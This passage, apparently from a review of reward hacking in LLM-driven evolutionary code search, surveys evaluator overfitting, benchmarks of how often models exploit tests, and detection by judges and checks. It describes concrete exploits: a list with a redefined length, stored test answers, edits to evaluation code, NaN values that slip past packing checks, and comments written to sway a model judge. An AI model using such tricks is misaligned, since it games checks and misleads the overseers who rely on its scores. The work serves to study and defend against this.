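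Their main advice is to start with a small run, track some metrics that AlphaEvolve isn't optimising, and find out why those lag behind the score before paying for a larger run. They warn that building and repairing the evaluator takes a lot of work.

### Near-perfect scores in a search for DNA patterns

*The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) reports a much worse failure. Smith, an independent researcher, compared several ways of getting a language model to write an algorithm for finding motifs, the short DNA patterns that particular proteins bind to. The algorithm reads DNA sequences that one protein binds and returns candidate motifs. The evaluator then rates bound and unbound sequences by how well they match the best candidate.

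The measure of success is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen bound sequence gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen unbound one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two bound sequences get 0.9 and 0.4, and two unbound ones get 0.5 and 0.2. The bound sequence has the higher rating in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and perfect separation gives 1.

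During the search, programs competed on 15 synthetic proteins. The held-out test used 53 real ones, with random stretches of the human genome as the unbound sequences. Smith lists one run each of OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and CodeEvolve, and several of CodeEvolve variants with extra instructions or stored notes. Smith took 36 programs from all stages of these runs and scored them on the held-out test.

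On real data, mid-run programs from all three systems scored about 0.85 to 0.86. Programs from the end of the runs had search scores near 1.0, but on real data they scored only 0.58 to 0.60 or returned no motifs. OpenEvolve had a program at 0.850 within ten evaluations and reached its peak of 0.862 by about the thousandth, so the later part of the run made the result worse.

One of the programs that returned nothing had a search score of 1.0197. An AUROC can't exceed 1, so the score must have included something else. It may have been a speed bonus, which Smith mentions when describing the evaluator's feedback in an earlier experiment.

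This kind of failure can also happen without evolution. Smith also had the model write 114 programs without building on earlier ones, and the program with the highest search score failed on real data. In a simulation that drew *N* of these programs and kept the one with the best search score, the winner's average held-out score fell as *N* grew. In the same simulation on 83 programs written with a different prompt, that average rose steadily, because none of them had a very high search score but collapsed on real data. This fits the first section's calculation for rare exploits, in which a larger search is more likely to include a bad program that scores well.

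The results don't show whether the final programs had overfitted to the 15 test cases or exploited something common to all the synthetic data, because the held-out test used different cases and a different kind of data. Scoring the same programs on new synthetic proteins would distinguish between the two explanations.

They are also weak evidence of how often such collapses happen. Smith studied one task with one language model, a search score based on 15 cases, and a single run of each main system. Results can vary greatly between runs. The best held-out score in the study, 0.8819, came from a variant of CodeEvolve, but two more runs with the same settings scored 0.8052 and 0.7022.

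### Repeated scoring and fixed seeds

Noise is the easiest of these errors to reduce. Averaging *k* independent scores divides their standard deviation by √*k*, so halving the noise takes four times as much computation. Cheng and colleagues recommend taking the median of several scores, because a single outlier barely affects it. One of their tasks was to control congestion in a simulated network where data flows start at slightly random times. On that task, GEPA, which first tests each new program on a small sample, rejected 89 to 97 per cent of proposals. Many were probably bad, but the researchers warn that noise in these small-sample comparisons can also lead GEPA to reject good programs.

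The evaluator can save compute by scoring every program once and repeating the test only for those about to become the new best. It should then discard the first score. If luck inflated that score by 0.03, averaging it with three new scores would still leave an expected error of 0.0075.

Kramár and colleagues simulated a simplified search to decide whether extra scoring was worthwhile. They modeled each new program's score as the original program's score plus a random improvement and a random measurement error. Such a simulation takes almost no computation and can show how much progress a real search would lose to noise.

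Fixing the random seed, the number that determines a program's sequence of random choices, makes scores repeatable, which Google's advice to AlphaEvolve customers favours. But each score still depends partly on how well the program happens to suit that seed. In the network task, every program would face the same start times. A program that happened to suit them might average 0.80 over all possible start times but score 0.83 on these every time. Its children could inherit the advantage, so the search would start fitting programs to one test case.

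A shared seed makes comparisons fairer because all programs face the same conditions. If each program's score has a standard deviation of 0.02 across seeds, the difference between two programs' scores has a standard deviation of 0.028 when they use different seeds. When they share a seed and their scores have a correlation of 0.9, that standard deviation falls to 0.009. A search could therefore test all programs on the same few seeds, change those seeds from time to time, and reserve others for the final test. After each change, it would have to rescore the leading programs to keep their scores comparable with those of new programs.

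### More cases, shorter programs and earlier stopping

Cheng and colleagues studied rules for running jobs on cheap cloud machines that the provider can take back at any time. Rules evolved on one pattern of availability did worse on unseen workloads, and using a more varied set of recordings reduced the problem. To prevent overfitting, the team recommends varied test cases, separate validation sets and a penalty for long programs.

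Detailed feedback can also encourage overfitting, because the language model can tailor its edits to individual cases. In the same task, the evolved rules cut costs by 7.7 per cent when the feedback gave only the overall result, and by 13.0 per cent when it listed the five worst scenarios. The reduction fell to 10.2 per cent when the feedback included a full breakdown for every recording.

The search used 30 per cent of the recordings for each configuration, but the final results cover all the recordings, including those used in the search. If a rule saved 10 per cent on the recordings used in the search and 5 per cent on the rest, the reported average would be about 6.5 per cent. Reporting the two groups separately would show the difference.

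Hiding the evaluator's code can prevent a model from reading the test cases and writing their answers into its programs. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Autonomy Belongs*, argue that when the test cases never change and the search can read them, it may produce programs tailored to those cases, and the score then exaggerates how well they work on new ones. They report that extending a coding agent's autonomy to judging programs inflated the score. Their system keeps the evaluator private and returns only a program's validity and score. Selection can still favour programs that happen to fit the hidden cases, because the search sees their scores.

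A length penalty discourages stored answers, but it works well only with a large test set. Suppose the score is the share of test cases solved, and storing one answer takes two lines of code. With 20 cases, each stored answer adds 0.05, so the penalty must exceed 0.025 per line. A useful 40-line routine would then lose more than 1.0, the highest possible score. With 2,000 cases, a penalty just over 0.00025 per line is enough, and the routine loses only about 0.01. Even then, a short program can contain a few constants that suit only the test data, as FunSearch's bin-packing rule did. Cheng and colleagues also note that length alone does not determine how well a program works.

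Smith's results strongly support early stopping, but the search score can't show when to stop, because it kept rising while performance on real data collapsed. Scores on a second set of data can show when to stop. *Improving VLMs on Scientific Chart Analysis via Autonomous Evolution* (2026) describes a search that ranks up to ten programs by their accuracy on training data, runs for 25 generations, and returns the program that did best on held-out data. If later programs overfit, the search can still return an earlier one.

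Stopping earlier also frees computation for more runs. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, tested three search strategies on five common tasks, varying the number of starting programs and the number of iterations for each. On one task, the best number of iterations was well below the number commonly used. On another, the strategy that looked worst with one starting program was best with forty. These comparisons measure how efficiently a search raises its score, so they don't show that shorter runs generalise better.

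### When held-out data becomes part of the search

Separating the two roles reduces overfitting, but the chart study goes too far in claiming that it prevents it. Data used to pick the winner is no longer fully held out, and picking the best of several results inflates the winning score, as it does during the search. If 25 finalists would each succeed on 80 per cent of all possible cases, and their failures are independent, the best result on 400 held-out cases will average about 84 per cent.

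The remedy is a third set of data that nobody uses until the choice is final, as in FunSearch's bin-packing tests.

People can also carry information from held-out data back into the search. Kramár and colleagues advise researchers to check held-out metrics after each run, work out why they lag, and change the evaluator before the next run. This is a good way to find flaws, but after several rounds the researchers have shaped the evaluator around those metrics, so a good result on them means less. The final test needs data that influenced none of these changes.

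Such tests seem to be rare in at least one field. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit by Yang and Shi of 27 systems that evolve code or settings for recommendation and ranking. None of them reported how much results varied between separate runs on a sealed test set.

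## Reviewing setups and programs for exploits, 2026

Researchers found most of the exploits described so far only after a program had used them to get a suspicious score. In 2026 several groups tried to catch them earlier. Google DeepMind gave AlphaEvolve users a tool that reviews the evaluator before a search starts. The electronics company NEC built a system in which an AI agent reads each program during the search, and Google Cloud published a list of checks for customers to add to their evaluators. These measures catch some exploits, but none of the developers has reported how many go undetected.

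### Reviewing the evaluator before the search

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* follows 11 mathematicians at US and European universities who used AlphaEvolve for three months on research problems they chose. Together they set up more than 2,300 experiments, or about 210 each.

A mathematician describes the problem in ordinary language, and a language-model assistant writes the starting program, the evaluator, and code that draws the result. Before the full search, the mathematician test-runs the starting program in a sandbox to see its scores and the drawing. A critique agent, also a language model, checks the setup for weaknesses that have led to exploits before, which the AlphaEvolve team listed in the agent's prompt.

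Testing the evaluator on the starting program takes little time and compute compared with a full search, which can take days and thousands of model calls. The test reveals obvious mistakes, such as a score with the wrong sign. But the starting program is usually a simple, legitimate attempt at the problem, so it is unlikely to trigger an exploit that the evaluator allows.

The assistant can also damage an evaluator that has already passed the review. One participant complained that asking it to update one function sometimes "destroys the rest of the evaluation code". The evaluator may therefore need another review after any edit.

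### A list with a false length

One mathematician reported that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list and redefined its length. The study gives no further detail, but an invented example shows how this could work. Suppose the goal is to find as many whole numbers as possible with some property. The evaluator checks each number in the list and returns the list's length as the score. In Python, a program can define its own kind of list and choose what the length function returns for it. A list of three valid numbers could then pass the check and score a million.

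Counting the numbers while checking them would give the correct score of 3. Running the program in a separate process that returns its answer as plain text would also work, since text can't carry a redefined length function.

According to the researchers, the critique agent was good at identifying common exploits before the search began. Exploits still appeared often during the searches, and one participant said that when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". Both can be true, because a list of known weaknesses doesn't cover new ones.

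The study can't show how much the critique agent helped, because it doesn't count the agent's correct and false warnings or compare experiments with and without it. The researchers kept the evaluators and programs from all the experiments, which could support such a count, but they used the numerical data mainly as background to interviews and messages. They acknowledge that the empirical evidence for their tools is limited. They also built the tools themselves, and participants could ask the development team for help.

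### Judging progress from pictures

The evolved programs were often more than 1,000 lines long, so the mathematicians rarely judged progress by reading them. Instead, they looked at the score chart, the objects the programs had constructed, and plots of those objects. This can expose a large error quickly. A printout of the list in the example above would show three numbers beside a score of a million. A plot of a circle packing would show large overlaps between circles, but not an overlap of 0.000001.

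Participants often ran a short search, looked at the results, changed the setup and started again. They committed to a search lasting days only after several rounds. A short search tests the evaluator better than a single test run because selection has had time to expose some of the evaluator's flaws.

Some of the changes were meant to give the search more guidance, which can create new exploits. In one exchange, a mathematician wanted to cut every edge of a shape with as few hyperplanes (flat slices) as possible. Counting only complete solutions didn't show AlphaEvolve whether it was getting closer. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested allowing missed edges but penalizing them heavily. The mathematician warned that in this kind of problem, cutting 99 per cent of the edges is very different from cutting them all.

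A safe penalty can be calculated here. Let the score be −*h* − *wm*, where *h* is the number of hyperplanes, *m* the number of missed edges and *w* the penalty per missed edge. A partial solution can be completed by adding at most one hyperplane per missed edge, which gives a score of at least −*h* − *m*. If *w* is greater than 1, the completed solution always scores higher than the partial one, so the best possible score belongs to a complete solution. Few problems allow such a simple repair. One participant asked for a separate display of the best score with no violations, which works for any penalty as long as the evaluator detects every violation.

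### An agent that reads every program

Ishibashi and colleagues made the review part of the search. Their system, Vesper, uses coding agents, which are AI systems that can read files, run programs and correct errors over many steps. Each agent works in its own copy of a repository that holds both the algorithm and the evaluation code. After the evaluator scores the resulting program, a second agent reads it and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Vesper never uses a flagged program as a parent.

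The researchers tested Vesper on the problem of packing 26 circles into a unit square. Each run could use up to 40 million tokens. Either gpt-5.2-codex, the stronger model, or gpt-5.1-codex-mini, the cheaper one, wrote the programs, and gpt-5.1-codex-mini did all the reviewing. In half the settings, the agents that wrote programs could also query a database of past attempts. The table averages two runs per setting, except in the last column, which gives the best valid score from either run.

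| Model | Database | Review | Programs | Flagged | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2-codex | No | Yes | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | No | No | 452 | – | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | Yes | Yes | 568 | 16.6% | 2.63110 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | Yes | No | 742 | – | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | No | Yes | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | No | No | 110 | – | 2.63586 |
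| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | Yes | 87 | 0% | 2.61232 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | No | 90 | – | 2.63598 |

The paper's claim that reviewing improved gpt-5.2-codex's results is true only in that the top score came from a real packing instead of being an impossible number above 10¹⁰. After the researchers discarded scores above 3, the best valid score was lower with reviewing in three of the four comparisons and no higher in the fourth.

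Cost may partly explain the lower scores. With the stronger model, runs with a review produced about a quarter fewer programs from the same budget. With the cheaper model, they produced only 3 to 8 per cent fewer, which seems too little to explain the lower scores. With two runs per setting, chance could account for much of the difference in scores.

For this problem, a short calculation can replace some of the review. The circles don't overlap, so their total area is at most 1, and the sum of the squared radii is at most 1/π. For 26 circles, the sum of the radii can then be at most √(26/π), or about 2.877. An evaluator can reject any higher score immediately. An exact check of the circles' positions and sizes, run outside the candidate program, would also catch invalid packings below that limit. A reviewer is more useful for problems where no such check exists.

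### What the reviewer may have missed

Ishibashi and colleagues did not measure the reviewer's errors. No impossible scores remained in the reviewed runs, so the reviewer seems to have caught the crudest exploits, but subtler ones may have passed. Some flagged programs may have been legitimate.

Rescoring every packing with a strict checker would expose any program that the reviewer had accepted despite an invalid packing. But a valid packing would not prove that the reviewer was wrong to flag a program, because the program might have copied published coordinates instead of searching for them.

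The zero flags for gpt-5.1-codex-mini should be interpreted with particular care because the same model wrote and reviewed the programs and might miss its own exploits. However, its highest score in the runs without a review was 2.63598, so it produced no impossible scores there either.

Another comparison in the paper suggests that what an agent can access matters, as well as which model it uses. Ishibashi and colleagues also ran OpenEvolve with gpt-5.2-codex and no reviewer, and none of the about 1,500 programs produced per run scored above 3. (OpenEvolve's best score was 2.54142. The 2.63599 listed under OpenEvolve in the earlier table of circle packings is Vesper's.) In OpenEvolve the model returns a piece of code in a single reply, whereas a Vesper agent can inspect and change the files around the algorithm. The paper doesn't describe a step that restores the original evaluation code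 before scoring, or explain how programs reached scores of 10¹⁰. Scoring each algorithm with a clean copy of the evaluator would remove one possible route to such scores.

### Whether stronger models exploit more often

Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models produce more exploits, based on a comparison of two models from one company on one problem. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Rogero (2026) finds that stronger models use more sophisticated exploits, but says the evidence is mixed on whether they use them more often. METR found that, on its software tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup, while other studies found that stronger models cheated less.

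The studies disagree partly because they count different things. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had AI agents build 30 pieces of software, from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined those features. The researchers measured the gap between the two pass rates. If a database program passes all the visible tests but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones, for instance, the gap is 65 percentage points.

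Stronger models had smaller gaps, but deliberate exploits were rare. Most gaps arose because features that worked separately failed together, or because the program mishandled unusual cases. A weak model can therefore have a large gap without any deliberate exploits, so this result doesn't contradict the Vesper experiment.

One of SpecBench's rare exploits shows how selection adds to the problem. An agent built a working 7,900-line C compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it produced a 2,900-line version that looked up stored answers to the visible tests, passing 97 per cent of those and none of the hidden ones. Because the search ranks versions by their visible score, it selected the lookup table.

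A model's training can affect how often it exploits shortcuts more than its general ability does. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on tasks that offered shortcuts, such as reading a file that contained the answers. Exploit rates ranged from 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero but different later training, had a rate of 0.6 per cent. R1-Zero's later training consisted of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. Models with rates near zero on the standard tasks exploited more on harder versions, so a low rate on easy problems may not carry over to a difficult search.

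A model can also have a low exploit rate because it makes little progress on the task. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and had two language models judge whether each agent had used them. A Kimi model used them in 20.8 per cent of all runs, but in 46.8 per cent of the runs in which it engaged with the task. The other models' rates ranged from 50.0 to 76.1 per cent over all runs. The larger of two Gemini models had a slightly lower rate than the smaller, and the larger of two Claude models had a higher rate than the smaller, but both differences were within the reported margins of error.

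A model needs little ability to find a crude exploit. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) reports that exploits appeared particularly in smaller models during training on machine-learning problems. One model shuffled the sample answer file supplied with a task and submitted it as a solution.

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) found no significant trend over time in how often models exploited programming tests. The rate fell among Anthropic's reasoning models, but the researchers could not rule out that the exploits had merely moved to harder problems.

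The evidence does not support a general rule about how often stronger models cheat, and such a rule would be of little use in a search. Even at DeepSeek-V3's rate of 0.6 per cent, 1,000 programs would contain about six exploits. Choosing a model with a low rate may reduce the number of exploits, but it cannot make up for a weak evaluator.

### Model judges and held-out tests

To measure how reliable language models are as reviewers, Gabor and colleagues compared model judges with held-out tests on 154 difficult programming-contest problems. They gave coding agents some of each problem's tests and withheld the rest, up to ten. The agents could cheat by storing the answers to the visible tests or editing the test files. Each judge read the problem and the final program and decided whether the program was cheating.

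Most judges made few mistakes. On problems with clear rules, GPT-4.1 and an older Claude Sonnet model agreed with the human reviewers every time. Across all problems, including ambiguous ones where people could disagree, GPT-5 missed 2 of 12 exploits and wrongly flagged 3 of the other 296 programs.

That is encouraging, but 12 exploits are too few to estimate a detection rate precisely. Catching 10 of 12 is compatible with a true rate from about 52 to 98 per cent. The human reviewers also focused on programs that some automatic method had flagged and only spot-checked the rest, so they probably never saw any exploit that every method missed.

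On the clear problems, 9 of 435 programs passed all the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Two were exploits, three used shortcuts that happened to work on the visible tests, and four were legitimate attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three other programs used such shortcuts but passed all the visible and held-out tests.

The tests wrongly flagged the four honest programs as cheating, but a search should reject those programs anyway because they don't solve the problem. A test can reject a program without determining whether it cheats, while a model judge can explain why the program looks suspicious. Gabor and colleagues also suggest using held-out tests as a first filter in large studies, because calls to a model judge cost more.

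*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) tested how well language models detect exploits in 517 records of AI agents at work, covering 54 kinds of exploit. GPT-5.2 detected 45 per cent of exploits when it saw one record at a time and 63 per cent when it could compare several. The models had more trouble with exploits that depended on the meaning of the task than with those visible in the form of the code.

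Many exploits in evolutionary search are similarly hard to spot without considering what the code is supposed to do. A program that leaves most experts out of a mixture-of-experts model can look like ordinary load-balancing code, unless the judge considers that every token needs an expert. In the KV-cache study, the whole exploit was a missing five-character slice. Showing the judge the parent program, the changes and the difference in score could help. The improvement from 45 to 63 per cent makes this worth trying, although those tests did not involve parent and child programs.

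### A judge inside the loop

A judge that works well for occasional use can be too weak for a long search. Suppose a search produces 10,000 programs, 100 of which contain exploits. A judge with GPT-5's error rates from EvilGenie would catch about 83 of those 100, miss about 17, and wrongly flag about 100 programs without exploits. If one of the missed programs had the highest score, the search could still select it as the best.

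Selection makes those errors more important. After the judge removes the exploits it detects, only the ones it missed remain, and their offspring may escape detection in the same way.

A program's text can also influence the judge. For example, a comment might claim that a mathematician has already verified the result. Gabor and colleagues point out that held-out tests are less vulnerable to such text. Removing comments before the review would help, although function and variable names could still mislead the judge.

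Frontis-MA1 uses o3-mini to judge each program's code before execution. If o3-mini detects an exploit, the program never runs and receives a reward of −0.5. This saves computation and keeps recognised attacks away from the evaluator. But the judge doesn't have the program's output or score, which may be the clearest signs that something is wrong. Vesper reviews programs after scoring, when both are available, but by then the suspicious program has already run. A search could review each program quickly before running it, then more thoroughly if it is about to become the new best.

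### Weights and instructions in Google's advice

Google Cloud begins its advice to AlphaEvolve customers with scores that combine several goals. If the total is *w*₁*S*₁ + *w*₂*S*₂ + *w*₃*S*₃, a program may raise *S*₂ and neglect the rest. Google recommends reducing *w*₂ in that case and expects calibration to take two or three trial runs. This can correct an imbalance seen in the trials, but a later program may find a trade-off that no earlier program tried.

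Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches* gives a safer rule for cases where a secondary score serves only to break ties. For a program that plays a game, the suggested score is

matches won + *w* × (points scored / points possible), with *w* < 1.

The fraction is never more than 1, so one more win outweighs any difference in points. With *w* = 0.5, a program with three wins and no extra points scores 3, while one with two wins and every possible point scores 2.5. The guarantee holds only if trusted code counts the wins and points.

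The same page recommends dividing each score by its value for the starting program, so that every score begins at 1. This puts scores with different units on a common scale but sets no upper limit. If a program skips the work and runs 1,000 times as fast, its speed score is 1,000 and can outweigh all the other scores, unless the evaluator ranks incorrect programs below all correct ones.

When programs break a rule despite a penalty, Google recommends increasing the penalty and, if that fails, telling the model that solutions which break the rule are invalid regardless of score. A higher penalty changes which programs the search keeps, but it is hard to know how high to set it. The instruction changes only what the model is likely to write, so the search will still select a program that breaks the rule and gets a high score.

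Experiments also suggest that instructions do not reliably prevent exploits. Rogero reproduces results from a 2025 METR test in which a model exploited the task in 80 per cent of runs. The rate was still 80 per cent when the prompt included "Please do not cheat", and 95 per cent when it asked for methods the task's designer had probably intended. In BAITBENCH, adding a validation rule to the prompt reduced the average rate only from 60.2 to 54.0 per cent.

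### Google's checks on the code

Google also lists technical checks that customers can build into the evaluator, plus a final test of the winning program. Each addresses a real failure but leaves a related one possible.

| Check | What it can catch | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Search the code for forbidden functions | Common ways to reach or alter other code | Ordinary statements that do the same |
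| Compare the fixed code with the original | Edits outside the evolve block | Changes that evolved code makes while running |
| Run the program twice on the same input | Results that depend on a lucky random draw | Exploits that work every time |
| Flag runs that finish in microseconds | Stored answers | Stored answers followed by a delay |
| Hide the scoring code from the model | Programs written to fit the scoring code | Flaws that the search finds by trial and error |
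| Test the winner on held-out data | Fitting to the test cases | Flaws in scoring code that both tests share |

The search for forbidden functions uses a syntax tree, a representation of the program's structure. Google's list includes `eval` and `exec`, which run text as code, and `getattr` and `setattr`, which read and change parts of an object by name. But a program can replace a library function without `setattr`, using an ordinary assignment such as `numpy.sum = my_sum`. It could also define a list with a false length without using any forbidden function. The check is quick and worth having, but separating the program from the scoring code gives stronger protection.

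Comparing the fixed code with the original would have caught the edits outside the evolve block in the KV-cache study.

Running a program twice and rejecting it if the answers differ can eliminate legitimate programs as well as ones that scored well by chance. In AlphaEvolve's search mode, where each program has a time limit, a small change in the machine's speed can change the answer. Giving the program a fixed number of steps and a fixed random seed would make the comparison fairer. In speed tests, the second run must not count towards the score, because the program could store its answer from the first run and return it almost instantly on the second.

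A short run time is useful evidence of an exploit, but it may also mean that the program has found a good formula. Adding the numbers from 1 to *n* takes *n* − 1 additions, while *n*(*n* + 1)/2 takes a few operations for any *n*. The evaluator can distinguish the formula from a stored answer by testing the program on new values of *n*.

To hide the scoring code, a customer has to keep it out of the files sent to AlphaEvolve. By default, the model receives only the evolve block, but Google Cloud highly recommends also including the surrounding fixed code for problems that require complex reasoning about a program's structure. If that code includes the scoring function, the model receives it too. The evaluator can also send the model short notes, called insights, to help with later edits. A note that describes exactly how a check rejected a program may help the model write one that passes the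 check for the wrong reason.

Google publishes no measurements of how well these checks work. The nearest evidence comes from Thaman's benchmark, where making the environment harder to exploit reduced the exploit rate from about 6.5 to 0.8 per cent without reducing success on the tasks. In one example, an agent copied answers from a folder meant for the grader, but solved the task without exploiting anything once Thaman removed its access to the folder. This supports hiding answers and scoring files. However, the benchmark did not breed new programs from the highest scorers, so the remaining 0.8 per cent could matter much more in an evolutionary search.

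Google also advises customers to test the evaluator with deliberately broken functions before starting. Its examples concern compiler errors and infinite loops, but invalid numbers are worth including too. In standard floating-point arithmetic, a calculation with no meaningful result returns NaN ("not a number"), and any test of whether NaN is less than or greater than another number returns false. An evaluator for circle packing might reject two circles if the distance between their centres is less than the sum of their radii, and reject a circle if its edge lies outside the square. Circles with NaN positions and radii of a billion would pass both tests. Accepting a packing only if every distance is at least the required one fixes this, because that comparison is also false for NaN.
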